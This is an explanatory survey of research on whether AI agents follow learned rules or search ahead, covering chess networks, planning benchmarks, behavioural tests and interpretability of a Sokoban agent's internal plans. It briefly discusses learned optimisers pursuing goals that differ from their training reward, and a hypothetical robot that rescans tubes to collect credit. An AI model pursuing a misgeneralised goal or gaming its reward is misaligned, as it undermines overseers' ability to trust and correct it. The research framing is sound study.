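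The proof turns logic puzzles into planning problems. Each puzzle is a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and solving it means finding values for the letters that satisfy every condition. In the planning version, the agent acts by choosing a value for each letter and ticking off the conditions its choices satisfy. A small, fast and complete universal plan would solve every puzzle of a given size quickly, but nobody knows a fast general method for these puzzles, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

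If the plan is allowed to be huge, the difficulty disappears, because a complete table can be organised so that looking up an answer is quick. If the plan is allowed to be slow, a short search program is enough. It works out the shortest route to the goal, takes the first step, discards the rest and starts again. It solves problems that no small and fast set of rules can solve, but only by taking more time. The same theorem would apply to a search program with a strict time limit.

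Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström (2000), in *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, let plans include random choices. For a restricted class of problems, they found plans that are small, fast and complete in a probabilistic sense. In tests, neither these plans nor a conventional planner was consistently faster.

These theorems are about the hardest cases, such as logic puzzles, which a robot that delivers blood rarely has to solve. To find out how much an agent loses in practice, we have to compare agents with and without search on the same task.

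### Chess with search switched off

Chess suits this comparison because some chess programs can play with search switched off. Leela Chess Zero and DeepMind's AlphaZero each use a neural network to guide their search, as KataGo does in Go. The network's policy part gives a probability for each move, and its value part estimates who is winning.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, ran a tournament between several versions of these programs and others. They measured strength in Elo ratings:

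| Program | Policy part alone | Value part alone | With 400 search simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |

The policy part alone comes closest to a rule-following agent, since it plays the move to which the network assigns the highest probability. The value part alone searches one move deep, because the program tries each legal move and compares the resulting positions.

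If one player's rating is d points lower than another's, the usual formula for the weaker player's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. Leela's policy part is 566 points below the full program, so it should score about 4% against it. AlphaZero's is 693 points below, which gives about 2%. In return, the policy parts are much faster. Leela's took about 4 milliseconds per move, compared with 116 for the version with search.

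Without search, a program has almost no chance against the same program with search, but better training can make up for much of the loss. Leela's policy part is 515 rating points stronger than AlphaZero's, and it should score about 26% against AlphaZero with search. Both networks learned from games that their own programs played using search. The ratings therefore show the effect of removing search during play, but not how well a program would play if it had also been trained without search. They also don't show whether Leela's network looks ahead internally.

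### Learning to predict a search program's answers

Ruoss and colleagues also trained their own networks. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had the search program Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. The resulting 15 billion estimates would have taken one computer about 8,900 days. The largest network, with 270 million weights, learned to predict these estimates from the position and the move.

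The network had a rating of 2299 in the tournament, about the same as Leela's policy network. The version of Stockfish it learned from was rated 2711, so the network should score about 9% of the points against it. Almost every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data, so the network can't have succeeded just by memorising.

The network's Lichess rating was 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. To explain the gap, Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games that programs play on, that the ratings of people and programs aren't properly comparable, and that programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. The higher rating comes from 174 games of fast chess, so it doesn't show that the network would beat grandmasters who had hours to think.

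This network doesn't play out any continuations, but it still compares predicted outcomes, so it isn't a pure rule-follower. It estimates the chance of winning for each legal move and picks the move with the highest estimate. Ruoss and colleagues therefore also trained a clone, which learned only to predict Stockfish's preferred move. In a comparison of small networks trained on a million games, the clone solved 65.7% of chess puzzles, while the network that scored moves solved 83.3%.

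Part of this difference came from the amount of training data. A position has about 30 legal moves on average, so it gives the network that learns scores about 30 examples and the clone only one. In games between the two networks, the clone was 492 rating points weaker. With equal numbers of training examples, it was 252 points weaker, which raised its expected score from about 6% to about 19%. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that much of the remaining gap exists because the clone learns which move is best without learning how good the others are.

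The networks also did worse in unfamiliar positions. One of the smaller networks was rated 2054 in ordinary chess but only 1539 in Fischer random chess, where the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order. A search program can apply the rules of chess to a shuffled position as easily as to a normal one, but Ruoss and colleagues didn't test one this way, so we don't know how much search would have reduced the drop.

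In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), members of the Leela project reported matching the earlier grandmaster-level networks with about 30 times less computation, mainly by changing how the network represents the board. Later that year, a DeepMind team reported in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* that search still improved a language model trained on board games, whether a separate program did the searching or the model wrote out the search itself.

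### Dithering in won positions

The network trained by Ruoss and colleagues sometimes failed to finish games it had practically won. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports how many moves the checkmate will take. The training data recorded every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, so the training did not favor quick wins over slow ones.

In one game, the network could force checkmate in three moves but chose a move that led to checkmate in five. The slower method would still win if the network stuck to it, but it has no record of its earlier moves, so it may switch to a different winning method on each turn. Every extra move is another chance to make a mistake, and some winning positions ended in draws or losses.

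Jonsson and Bäckström describe a simpler case of the same problem. Suppose a robot has to press a start button, and beside it is a lamp irrelevant to the task. When the lamp is on, the robot's planner produces "switch the lamp off, then press start". When the lamp is off, it produces "switch the lamp on, then press start". Both plans work if carried out in full, but if the robot takes only the first step of each plan before planning again, it will switch the lamp on and off forever. A planner that always finds the shortest plan avoids this, because each step then brings the robot closer to the goal.

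A belief-desire-intention agent would avoid this problem by remembering which plan it had started. Ruoss and colleagues instead brought back search for the chess network. When the network gives each of its top five moves a winning chance above 99%, the program plays whichever of them Stockfish, a search program, ranks highest. The network's results in play therefore include some help from search in positions it was already winning.

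### How much training replaces how much search?

More training can reduce how much search a network needs. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones measured this in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. He trained many programs similar to AlphaZero, with networks of different sizes, and varied how much they searched. A program trained with ten times as much computation could play equally well with about 15 times less computation during play, down to a minimum of one position evaluated per move.

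Suppose a program uses 225 units of computation per move. With 10 times as much training, it could play equally well with 15 units, and with 100 times as much, with one. If the original training used a million units, the tenfold increase takes nine million more and saves 210 units per move, so it reduces total computation after about 43,000 moves. A company whose robots make millions of similar decisions might prefer more training, while someone with one unusual problem to solve would do better to use more search.

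Jones used small boards and programs that learned from their own searches, so the figure of 15 may not apply elsewhere. The exchange keeps strength constant, but the same network is still weaker without search, as the chess ratings show.

### Language models that answer immediately

We can make a similar comparison with language models by asking them to answer with or without a chain of thought. A model that answers immediately can do only a limited amount of computation first, while one that writes out intermediate steps can use each step to work out the next.

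A chain of thought is only sometimes search. A model that multiplies two large numbers step by step is following a procedure, with no alternatives to compare. It is searching if it tries one proof, finds that it fails and tries another. So the benefit of a chain of thought comes partly from search and partly from having more time and somewhere to keep notes.

The benefit of reasoning step by step before answering varies greatly with the task. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) found that adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised an early model's score on a set of arithmetic problems from 18% to 79%. But *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague et al., 2024), which reviewed over 100 papers and tested 14 models, found large gains mainly in mathematics and logic. On a broad test of knowledge, answering immediately was almost as accurate as reasoning first,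 unless the question or the answer contained an equals sign.

Models have also become better at answering immediately. In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, without a chain of thought, could solve half of the mathematics problems that take a person about three and a half minutes. He found that this length of time had been doubling roughly every nine months. If this continues, models will be able to solve harder problems without written reasoning each year. But the estimate covers only mathematics, and it can't show whether the model looked ahead internally while it produced the answer.

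### Hand-written rules in NetHack

In some tasks, the quality of the rules matters more than whether the agent searches or learns. One example is NetHack, a computer game in which the player explores a dungeon that is different every time. A game can last tens of thousands of turns, and one mistake can end it. Much of the dungeon is hidden and many events are random, so a plan's outcome is hard to predict.

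The NeurIPS conference held a NetHack contest in 2021. According to *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023), the best hand-written bots had a median score more than four times that of the best bots that used neural networks. The winning program, AutoAscend, contained a hierarchy of strategies for tasks such as fighting, exploring and finding food. Urgent strategies could interrupt others, much as in a behaviour tree.

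Piterbarg and colleagues then trained networks to imitate AutoAscend. The networks did better when the recordings also showed which strategy AutoAscend was following, but larger networks and more data weren't enough to match it. In 2024, Wołczyk and colleagues used further reinforcement learning to raise the best score for a neural network in one version of the game from about 5,000 points to over 10,000. These results show that hand-written rules could beat learned policies in a game far too varied for a table of responses, but they are older than the language models of 2026 and don't show how the two approaches compare now.

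### Planning problems where search made things worse

In *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner (2026) trained neural networks to estimate how many steps would remain to the goal after each available action. They used each network's estimates both in a greedy version, which took the action with the best estimate at every step, and to guide a search program.

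Like the chess network, the greedy version compares predicted outcomes but never works through a sequence of future actions. This table shows the share of test problems that each version solved:

| Task | Greedy | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Rearranging blocks | 100% | 79% |
| Delivering packages | 73% | 57% |
| Sokoban, competition problems | 14% | 32% |
| Sokoban, 10 × 10 grids | 68% | 100% |
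| PushWorld, easiest level | 47% | 100% |

In the first task, the network trained on problems with up to 29 blocks and then solved problems with as many as 488. This supports Chapman's claim that such tasks have a structure that a small set of responses can capture. Sokoban and PushWorld are puzzles about pushing objects around a grid. In Sokoban, a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out, so an action that looks good now can make the puzzle unsolvable. This makes looking several steps ahead more useful.

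Search did worse on the first two tasks partly because the test problems were so large. The search program had to stop after examining 10,000 possibilities or after an hour, and it often hit one of these limits before it reached the goal. In the most extreme competition problem, which came from another task, the agent had over 46 million possible first actions.

Aichmüller and colleagues give another reason. A network that acts greedily only has to rank the actions available in one situation. A search program also has to compare estimates from different situations, for example to decide whether to continue with one partial plan or return to another. On problems much larger than those they had trained on, the networks still ranked actions well, but their estimates for different situations became less consistent.

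On a satellite-scheduling task, however, the greedy version solved 61% of the problems, while LAMA, a search program that uses no learning, solved all of them. As in the chess experiment, the networks had learned from the results of searches, so this experiment removes search only from the finished agent.

### Why a robot may gain little from more search

Search can also help less than expected because it scores actions badly. Zeer and colleagues added a search program to their cloned block-pushing robot, but this raised its success rate only to 18%. The program made small random changes to the policy's proposed movements, tried each version in a copy of the simulator and scored it by how much of the target the block covered.

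A larger search didn't raise the success rate any further. Looking two, four or eight rounds ahead gave the same 18%, with other settings unchanged. When the program kept the eight most promising possibilities in each round instead of four, an attempt took 87 seconds instead of 47 and the success rate fell to 10%. That is a fall from nine successes in 50 attempts to five, which could easily be chance.

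The score may be part of the problem. To turn the block round, the robot may first have to push it off part of the target, which temporarily lowers the score. A search program that looks only a short way ahead would reject this push, and examining more possibilities wouldn't help if it judged them all the same way. The program could also copy the simulator exactly and read the block's true position, advantages that a robot in a hospital wouldn't have.

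Zeer and colleagues made their program search less often. It first simulated the movement that the policy proposed, and ran the full search only if that movement would reduce the covered area by more than five percentage points. Otherwise it carried out the movement. This took about a third of the time, and the success rate stayed the same or improved in the settings they compared. The check misses some failures, such as a robot that makes no progress but doesn't move the block away from the target.

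## How can an observer tell whether an agent follows rules or searches?

Anyone who can read the hospital robot's program can see whether it compares predicted outcomes. But if the program is a trained network, or its maker keeps it secret, an observer may have to judge from the robot's behaviour alone. Watching the robot at work usually isn't enough, because the searching robot and the robot with five rules often act the same way. Once the hospital has repaired the scanner, and as long as the corridor is clear, both carry tubes to the laboratory and go back for more. So the observer has to create situations in which the two would act differently.

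### Changing an outcome or blocking a route

The observer can run roughly the same test on the robot that psychologists ran on rats when they spoiled the food. Suppose the scanner still gives credit for repeat scans and the robot keeps scanning one tube. The observer repairs the scanner and sends the robot a message that repeats no longer count. A searching robot adds this fact to its world model, finds that rescanning now scores 0 and leaves for the ward. A robot that got its rescanning rule from a selection program keeps rescanning. The observer has to check before the robot has made any scans that earn no credit, because a robot that works like ACT-R could learn from those scans without predicting anything.

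If the robot changes its behaviour at once, its choice depends on information about what the action now leads to. But a rule can use the same information, such as "if a message reports a scanner repair, go to the ward". A belief-desire-intention robot that finds the corridor blocked may also take the lift just because that is the next plan in its library. Changes that nobody was likely to have prepared for are better evidence of search, especially in combination. Twenty changes that can each be present or absent give over a million combinations, too many to write a separate rule for each. A few general rules might still cover them all, as Chapman's did for stacks of blocks.

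A robot that doesn't adjust may still be searching. It may not have understood the message, or its search may cover only routes.

Language models are even harder to test because they have learned from text that describes these experiments. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) proposes tests for agents that keep responding after an outcome loses its value. Excess habit should cause this only after long training, in agents that still know what their actions lead to, while weak goal-directed control should cause it after brief training too, in agents that know little about outcomes. But text about habits describes the first pattern, so a language model that shows it may only be reproducing what it has read. The paper also proposes switching off the pathway from cue to response, which is possible only if the agent has separate parts for habits and goals.

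### Giving the agent more time

Search programs usually choose better when they have more time to examine their options. KataGo, for example, lost fewer games to the ring attack when it searched more. If an agent chooses better after a pause with no new information, it must have done useful computation during the pause.

Extra computation need not be search. A rule-following robot could spend the extra seconds cleaning up a blurred camera image, recognise the bed more reliably and then apply its usual rule for obstacles. A language model that multiplies step by step may also use extra computation without searching. An observer can learn more by checking which problems the agent gets better at. If extra time helps mainly where the obvious first move leads to a dead end, a sharper image is a poor explanation. Some networks that play Sokoban solve more puzzles with extra thinking time, but researchers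 have to look inside them to learn how they use it.

If an agent doesn't improve with more computation, that is weak evidence that it doesn't search. The block-pushing robot did no better with a larger search, possibly because its program scored the options badly. A network that always performs the same number of calculations can't use extra time, even if some of those calculations look ahead.

### Is a goal or a rule the better explanation?

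Instead of looking for one decisive reaction, an observer can ask which description predicts the whole of an agent's behaviour better. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of description. A "device" is a mapping from inputs to outputs, and an "agent" is something that pursues a goal. If both are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / [P(path | agent) + P(path | device)]

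where P(path | agent) is the probability that the agent description gave to the path the system actually took.

They tested this with a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle chooses each move based on its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. Described as an agent, it takes the shortest route to one of the balloons, making mistakes at some rate. Neither description specifies in advance which responses or which balloon to expect, so each spreads its probability over all the possibilities.

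The table gives −ln P for each description, where a lower number means a better prediction:

| Path | Device | Agent | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 0.999 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | over 0.999 |
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | under 0.001 |
| 100 random steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |

For the first path, the difference is 18.16 − 11.31 = 6.85. The agent description therefore made the path e^6.85, or about 940, times more probable than the device description did, so the path counts as an agent with probability 940/941, or about 0.999. Neither description predicts the random path well, but it counts as a device with probability 0.92 because the method allows only these two classifications.

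The answer also depends on which goals and rules the observer allows. On another path, the triangle headed towards one balloon but turned to a different one before reaching it. The device description scored 64.49 on this path, where lower is better. The agent description scored 92.14 with a single fixed goal and 30.30 when the goal could occasionally change. A triangle following a simple rule such as "move towards the magenta balloon" would also look like an agent here, because the devices in this test can't detect balloons at a distance.

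A high probability of "agent" therefore means that a goal predicts the behaviour better than the rules the observer considered. It doesn't mean that the system searches. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, a Go program whose policy network plays well even without search. They call this network entirely reactive, although its behaviour is easiest to describe in terms of the goal of winning.

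### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* compares a goal with random choice instead of with a set of rules. It assumes that an agent with a given utility function takes each action with a probability proportional to

exp(β × expected utility of the action)

where β represents competence. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and at a very high β it nearly always takes the best action. The observer finds the β that best predicts what the agent did, then calculates how much better this prediction is than a random guess.

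Suppose a mouse can go towards some cheese or away from it, with a utility of 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. It goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction also gives that move a probability of 0.8, so the average log probability of the mouse's choices is

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

A random guess gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

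Success at an easy task is weak evidence that an agent has a goal. In one experiment, researchers used a simulated grid with a cliff and enlarged the area that counted as reaching the goal. The best policy's goal-directedness score fell because more policies could now succeed by accident.

The result also depends on what the observer measures. If the "goal" can be to behave exactly as the agent does, as in the bottle cap example, any policy that never acts at random gets the maximum score. A robot devoted to earning scan credits, however, may seem to have no goal if the observer doesn't think to measure them. Two almost identical policies can also get very different scores if a single different choice at the start leads them into different situations.

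Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that no such measure is objective and that each shows only how well a formal model fits a system. They ask, for example, whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. An experimenter could offer it different food, but there would always be other possible goals to tell apart. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if, among other conditions, the agent maximises utility perfectly and generalises perfectly to new environments, but these assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

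Even a perfect fit to a known goal wouldn't show whether the agent searches.

### Testing where the candidates disagree

If the observer can write down the candidate algorithms, it is more efficient to test the agent in situations where those algorithms would choose different actions. Wu, Wang and Yao did this with transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (2026). Each network had to guess which of four possible answers was the hidden one. Before guessing, it could spend part of a budget on tools that gave unreliable clues. The researchers varied the tools' reliability, the costs and the budget, so no fixed sequence of actions would work.

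They compared the networks with several candidates, including a full planner, which works out the value of every possible continuation, and a one-step method, which considers only how much the next clue would improve the guess. One network's reward depended on its final answer, minus costs. Another was rewarded for immediate progress. The researchers then tested both networks on 1,024 histories (records of the clues and actions so far) where the full planner and the one-step method choose different actions:

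| Reward in training | Agreed with full planner | Agreed with one-step method |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 88.7% | 8.1% |
| Immediate progress | 11.4% | 86.5% |

Another test changed only how many more tools the network could use later, from two to four, while keeping the clues and the actions available at that moment the same. The network trained on final answers changed its action probabilities almost as much as the full planner did, while the other network's probabilities hardly changed.

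Wu and colleagues also give a condition for identifying the closest candidate. They measure the distance between two policies by how much their action probabilities differ, averaged over the chosen histories. A distance of 0 means that the policies are identical on these histories, and 1 means that they never choose the same action. Suppose all the candidates are at least Δ apart, and the network is within ε of one of them. Every other candidate must then be at least Δ − ε from the network. The nearby candidate is therefore certain to be the closest if

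Δ > 2ε

With Δ = 0.3 and ε = 0.1, for example, every other candidate is at least 0.2 away.

They didn't show that their own histories meet this condition for every pair of candidates. When they added a planner that looks two tool calls ahead, the network trained on final answers was 0.043 from the full planner, 0.081 from the new one and 0.182 from the one-step method. The full planner was still the closest, but by a much smaller margin. If an observer leaves the right algorithm off the list, the comparison will still pick the closest candidate, which will be wrong.

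Even the right candidate on the list describes only the network's choices, and Wu and colleagues say their test doesn't identify a unique internal algorithm. Both candidates in the table compare predicted outcomes, so the experiment can distinguish deep from shallow look-ahead, but it can't distinguish search from rule-following.

### Rewriting a network as rules

An observer can also look for a set of rules that acts as the network does. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) turns a network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. Its method, VIPER, builds on DAgger and uses the network as the expert that corrects the tree. It also gives more weight to situations where the network estimates that the worst action is much worse than the best.

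Decision trees with fewer than 1,000 nodes got perfect scores in the video game Pong, a simpler version of Pong, and balancing a pole on a cart. In Pong, the tree received the positions of objects rather than the raw image. Because a tree consists of simple tests, a program can check it in ways that are very difficult for a network. In the simpler Pong, the check found a starting position from which the tree would lose, and the researchers fixed this by making the paddle slightly longer. But a proof about the tree applies to the network only if the two agree in all the situations that matter to the proof.

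A tree this large is also hard to understand. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a computer can always list the tests that led to an action, but a person can't work through a deep tree unaided.

Wang, Bulitko and colleagues (2026) produced much shorter rules in *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation*. They evolved simulated creatures that move around a grid eating grass, each controlled by a network with 300 weights. A transformer then took examples of a network's behavior and wrote a formula to match. One creature's formula amounts to "go left, up or right, whichever has the most grass, but go down if your age is a larger number than all three grass levels".

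This formula agreed with the network on 509 of 512 random inputs. This is one example from a preliminary experiment, and the creature wouldn't have encountered random inputs during its life. The formula also can never produce the action of staying in place, although the network has an output for it.

### Why 99% agreement may not be enough

Rules extracted from the hospital robot's network could match 99% of its decisions and still lack an instruction to stop for people, if people step in front of the robot in only 0.5% of those decisions. Random testing may miss such a gap, because a situation that makes up one in 10,000 inputs has only about a 5% chance of appearing in a sample of 512.

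Bastani and colleagues prove that the worse of two sets of rules can agree with the network more often. In their example, one set rarely disagrees with the network but makes a mistake that loses the entire reward, while the other disagrees much more often and loses almost nothing. VIPER therefore weights situations by how much reward a wrong action could lose. But the weights come from the network's own estimates, so they won't help if the network has failed to learn that a situation is dangerous.

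Disagreements also add up over a run, as a clone's mistakes do. If each step independently has a 1% chance of a disagreement, the chance of at least one in 100 steps is about 63%.

Even perfect agreement would show only that rules can produce the behaviour. The network might still make the same choices by looking ahead.

### The limit on what behaviour can show

Every test covers a finite number of situations, so an agent could pass by looking up the right answers in a table if its designer knew those situations in advance. Ned Block imagined a machine that converses this way, using replies its programmers chose for every possible conversation up to a certain length. He argued that the intelligence in the replies belongs to the programmers, although no conversation within that length would reveal this.

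An observer can rule out small tables by keeping the test secret. Suppose the observer waits until the robot is finished, then picks 1,000 of its 1.1 trillion possible situations at random. A table with a million entries would almost certainly contain none of the 1,000. If the robot acts sensibly in all of them, it must be using something more general than such a table.

The robot could be running a search program, a compact set of rules like Chapman's, or a network that has learned to copy a search program's choices. The time it takes might be a clue, since search often takes longer on harder problems, but a designer can add a delay to any set of rules. If two mechanisms give the same answers at the same speed throughout the test, the observer can tell them apart only by examining the computation inside.

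## Do capable learned policies still follow rules inside?

Researchers have found both rules and look-ahead inside several trained networks that act without a search program. Some networks get their answers from large numbers of local rules. A chess network and a puzzle-solving network compute future moves and use them to choose the current one, though the chess network sometimes computes a winning move and then plays a safer one. Language models sometimes choose a word before writing the words that lead up to it, but usually not far ahead.

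### How researchers look inside a network

A network processes its input in layers. Each layer produces many numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as its input. If the network makes a plan, the plan has to be somewhere in these numbers, but they have no labels showing what they represent.

Probing is one way to read a network's activations. Suppose a hospital has trained a network to steer its robot. On each journey, an engineer records the network's activations while the robot is still at the ward and notes whether it later takes the corridor or the lift. The engineer then trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the route from the activations. If the probe correctly predicts the route on new journeys, the activations at the ward contain information about the route.

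Activation patching tests whether the network uses such information. The engineer runs the network on two images, one with a bed in the corridor and one without, and copies some of the activations from the run without the bed into the run with it. If the robot now heads for the corridor despite the bed, the copied activations affect its choice of route. In ablation, the engineer sets some of the activations to zero and sees what changes.

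A successful probe doesn't show that the network has a plan. When the robot with five rules picks up a tube, anyone who knows its rules can predict that it will soon be at the scanner. A probe could too, even though the robot computes nothing about the scanner until it gets there. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a language model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict numbers several steps ahead, but the model only has to add 2 each time.

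The probe may also compute the answer itself. If the activations record only that there is a bed in the corridor, the probe can learn to link beds to the lift. Researchers compare it with a probe that receives only the raw input, or one that reads an untrained network. If either comparison probe is as accurate, the trained network may not have computed the answer.

Patching and ablation have weaknesses too. Setting activations to zero can put a network in a state that never occurred in training, so it may fail for reasons unrelated to planning. Cruz (2025) points out in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that patching one part can miss information spread over many parts.

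A network that uses information about its future actions may not be planning in the full sense. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) require that a planning agent form plans, which are sequences of possible future actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and use them to influence what it does. A network that predicts a single line of future moves and uses it to choose the current move is looking ahead, but it is searching only if it also compares that line with others.

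### Networks that work with a bag of heuristics

In the board game Othello, a player captures a row of the opponent's discs by placing a disc at each end of it. Researchers trained a network on lists of Othello moves to predict legal next moves. Using probes, they could determine the position of every disc from the network's activations, although the network was never given a board. This suggested that it had learned a general procedure for updating the board after each move.

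*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that the network instead tracks the board with many separate rules, each covering only a few squares. One rule is roughly "if nobody has played on square B4 yet, B4 is empty". Others change certain discs when a specific move follows a specific arrangement.

Nikankin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about language models that do arithmetic. Suppose a model has to add 47 and 35. One heuristic might raise the probability of every answer from 80 to 89, and another might raise the probability of every answer ending in 2. Neither heuristic adds the numbers, but 82 is the only answer that both make more likely. With enough such heuristics, a model can usually answer correctly without the step-by-step method that children learn at school.

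These findings show that a network can combine local rules to do a task that seems to need a general algorithm. But neither task involves choosing between courses of action. The Othello network was trained to predict legal moves, including bad ones, so looking ahead would not have helped it. To find out whether training can produce look-ahead, we need networks trained to win.

### A chess network that looks several moves ahead

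Leela Chess Zero's policy network plays strong chess even without its search program. The network has 15 layers and is well suited to these methods because it keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can patch one square at a time.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) studied puzzles with a single best line of play that Leela could solve and a weaker network found difficult. Suppose Leela can sacrifice a knight on the first move, the opponent has to capture it on the second, and Leela's queen gives checkmate on the third. If Leela's network picks the sacrifice because it has computed the checkmate, interfering with information about the third move should make it less likely to play the first.

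They tested this by making a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, so that the first move no longer worked. They then patched activations from the changed position into the original one, one square at a time. In the middle layers, the square where the third move would end had an unusually large effect on the probability of the correct first move. They also found that one attention head, a component that copies information between squares, carried information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Cutting that single connection also made the correct move much less likely. The network therefore represents a future move and uses it to choose the first one.

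Cruz extended this work to the fifth and seventh moves, which are Leela's own third and fourth. Patching showed that the fifth move's square matters in most kinds of puzzle. For the seventh move, a probe's accuracy was low but better than with an untrained network, so the seventh move seems to be near the limit of how far Leela looks ahead. Probes could also decode the opponent's replies, but patching showed no significant direct role for them. Either the network doesn't use this information directly, or it spreads it out in a way that patching misses.

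The mechanism also varies with the type of position. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues found matters most when the opponent captures on the square Leela has just moved to, and much less in other patterns. A general search program would use the same procedure for all these positions. Leela's look-ahead seems to combine several narrower mechanisms, although the network handles the third, fifth and seventh moves in similar ways.

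Some evidence suggests that Leela's network computes alternative lines. Cruz used 609 puzzles to study positions with more than one promising line. Interfering with the squares that mattered to one line often led the network to choose the other. We would expect this if the network had computed both, but it doesn't show how the network compares them. The puzzles were all chosen because look-ahead should help with them, so Leela may play many ordinary moves without it.

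### A Sokoban agent that builds plans from both ends

Stronger evidence of search comes from Sokoban, the game of pushing boxes onto targets. Bush and colleagues studied a network that learned the game by reinforcement learning. Its designers gave it no search program and no separate component for predicting what actions do. But it keeps a memory between moves and runs through its layers three times before each move.

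To see whether the agent forms plans, the researchers trained probes to predict two things about every square: the direction, if any, from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction, if any, in which the agent will next push a box off it. The probes did far better with the network's activations than with the raw board. When drawn as arrows, the predictions mostly joined up into routes from boxes to targets.

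They then looked for signs that the agent evaluates its plans. In some puzzles, the arrows first showed an obvious route that wouldn't work, then changed to a longer one that would. In others, the agent changed which box it would push to which target. The researchers also made the agent stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 puzzles, which gave the network 15 extra runs through its layers. The arrows became steadily more accurate during the wait. The evidence from individual puzzles is open to interpretation, but an iterative search would produce this improvement over time.

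For the last condition, they designed puzzles with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. They altered its activations to represent "never" on the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. If the arrows were only a by-product, this should have made little difference. The table shows how often the agent solved the puzzle by the long route, compared with random changes of similar size:

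| Layer altered | Agent's own route | Random change | Box's route | Random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The agent therefore acts on these plans. The plans also appeared at about the same stage of training as the agent's ability to solve more puzzles when given extra thinking time.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how a network of the same design builds its plans. They found that it stores them in "path channels", grids of activations with one number for each square. A high number in a "push right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. The network then builds a plan roughly as follows:

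1. It marks squares next to the boxes, the targets and the agent as possible beginnings or ends of a path.
2. It extends each path by a square or so at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. It prefers to go straight and turns mainly when it can't.
3. Where a path runs into a wall or another obstacle, it places a negative number. The same mechanism that extends paths carries the negative number back along the path and erases it, so that another path can replace it.
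4. If two paths would push a box in different directions, each weakens the other until only the stronger is left.

The researchers erased the stored contents of the 59 path channels at each step but let the network recompute what it could from the current board. The share of puzzles it solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels in the same way reduced the share by 10.5%. Because the first group was larger, the researchers also erased 37 path channels chosen at random, which reduced the share by 41.3%.

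Taufeeque and colleagues also changed the agent's behaviour more reliably by altering these channels than by using probes. For the agent's own movements, they succeeded 53% of the time with the channels and 21% with the probes. The researchers say the probes had also picked up channels that merely correlated with the plan.

Every step in this procedure is a local rule, such as "if this square's path goes right, extend it to the next square". But together the rules generate several possible paths, reject those that fail and select one of the rest, so the agent is searching. Ordinary search programs also consist of simple instructions. Whether an agent searches depends on what its rules compute together, not on whether each step is a rule.

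The search doesn't score paths as a conventional program would. Training penalised the agent for every step, but the path channels contain no measure of path length. The agent usually takes the shorter path because it connects a box to a target first. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the network is still an example of what Hubinger and colleagues warned about, a trained system that runs its own search to pursue a goal it has learned. Here the learned goal differs harmlessly from the training reward.

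Such a search may develop especially easily in Sokoban, because each part of the network corresponds to a square on the board. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man. They say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### A winning move that Leela finds and discards

A network that looks ahead may still not act on the result. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) used a technique called the logit lens to find, after each layer, which move Leela's network would play if the later layers added nothing. Early layers tend to favour simple captures, and later ones favour checks and more complicated ideas. Playing strength rises from a rating of 609 after the first layer to 1670 after the second-last and 2268 after the last.

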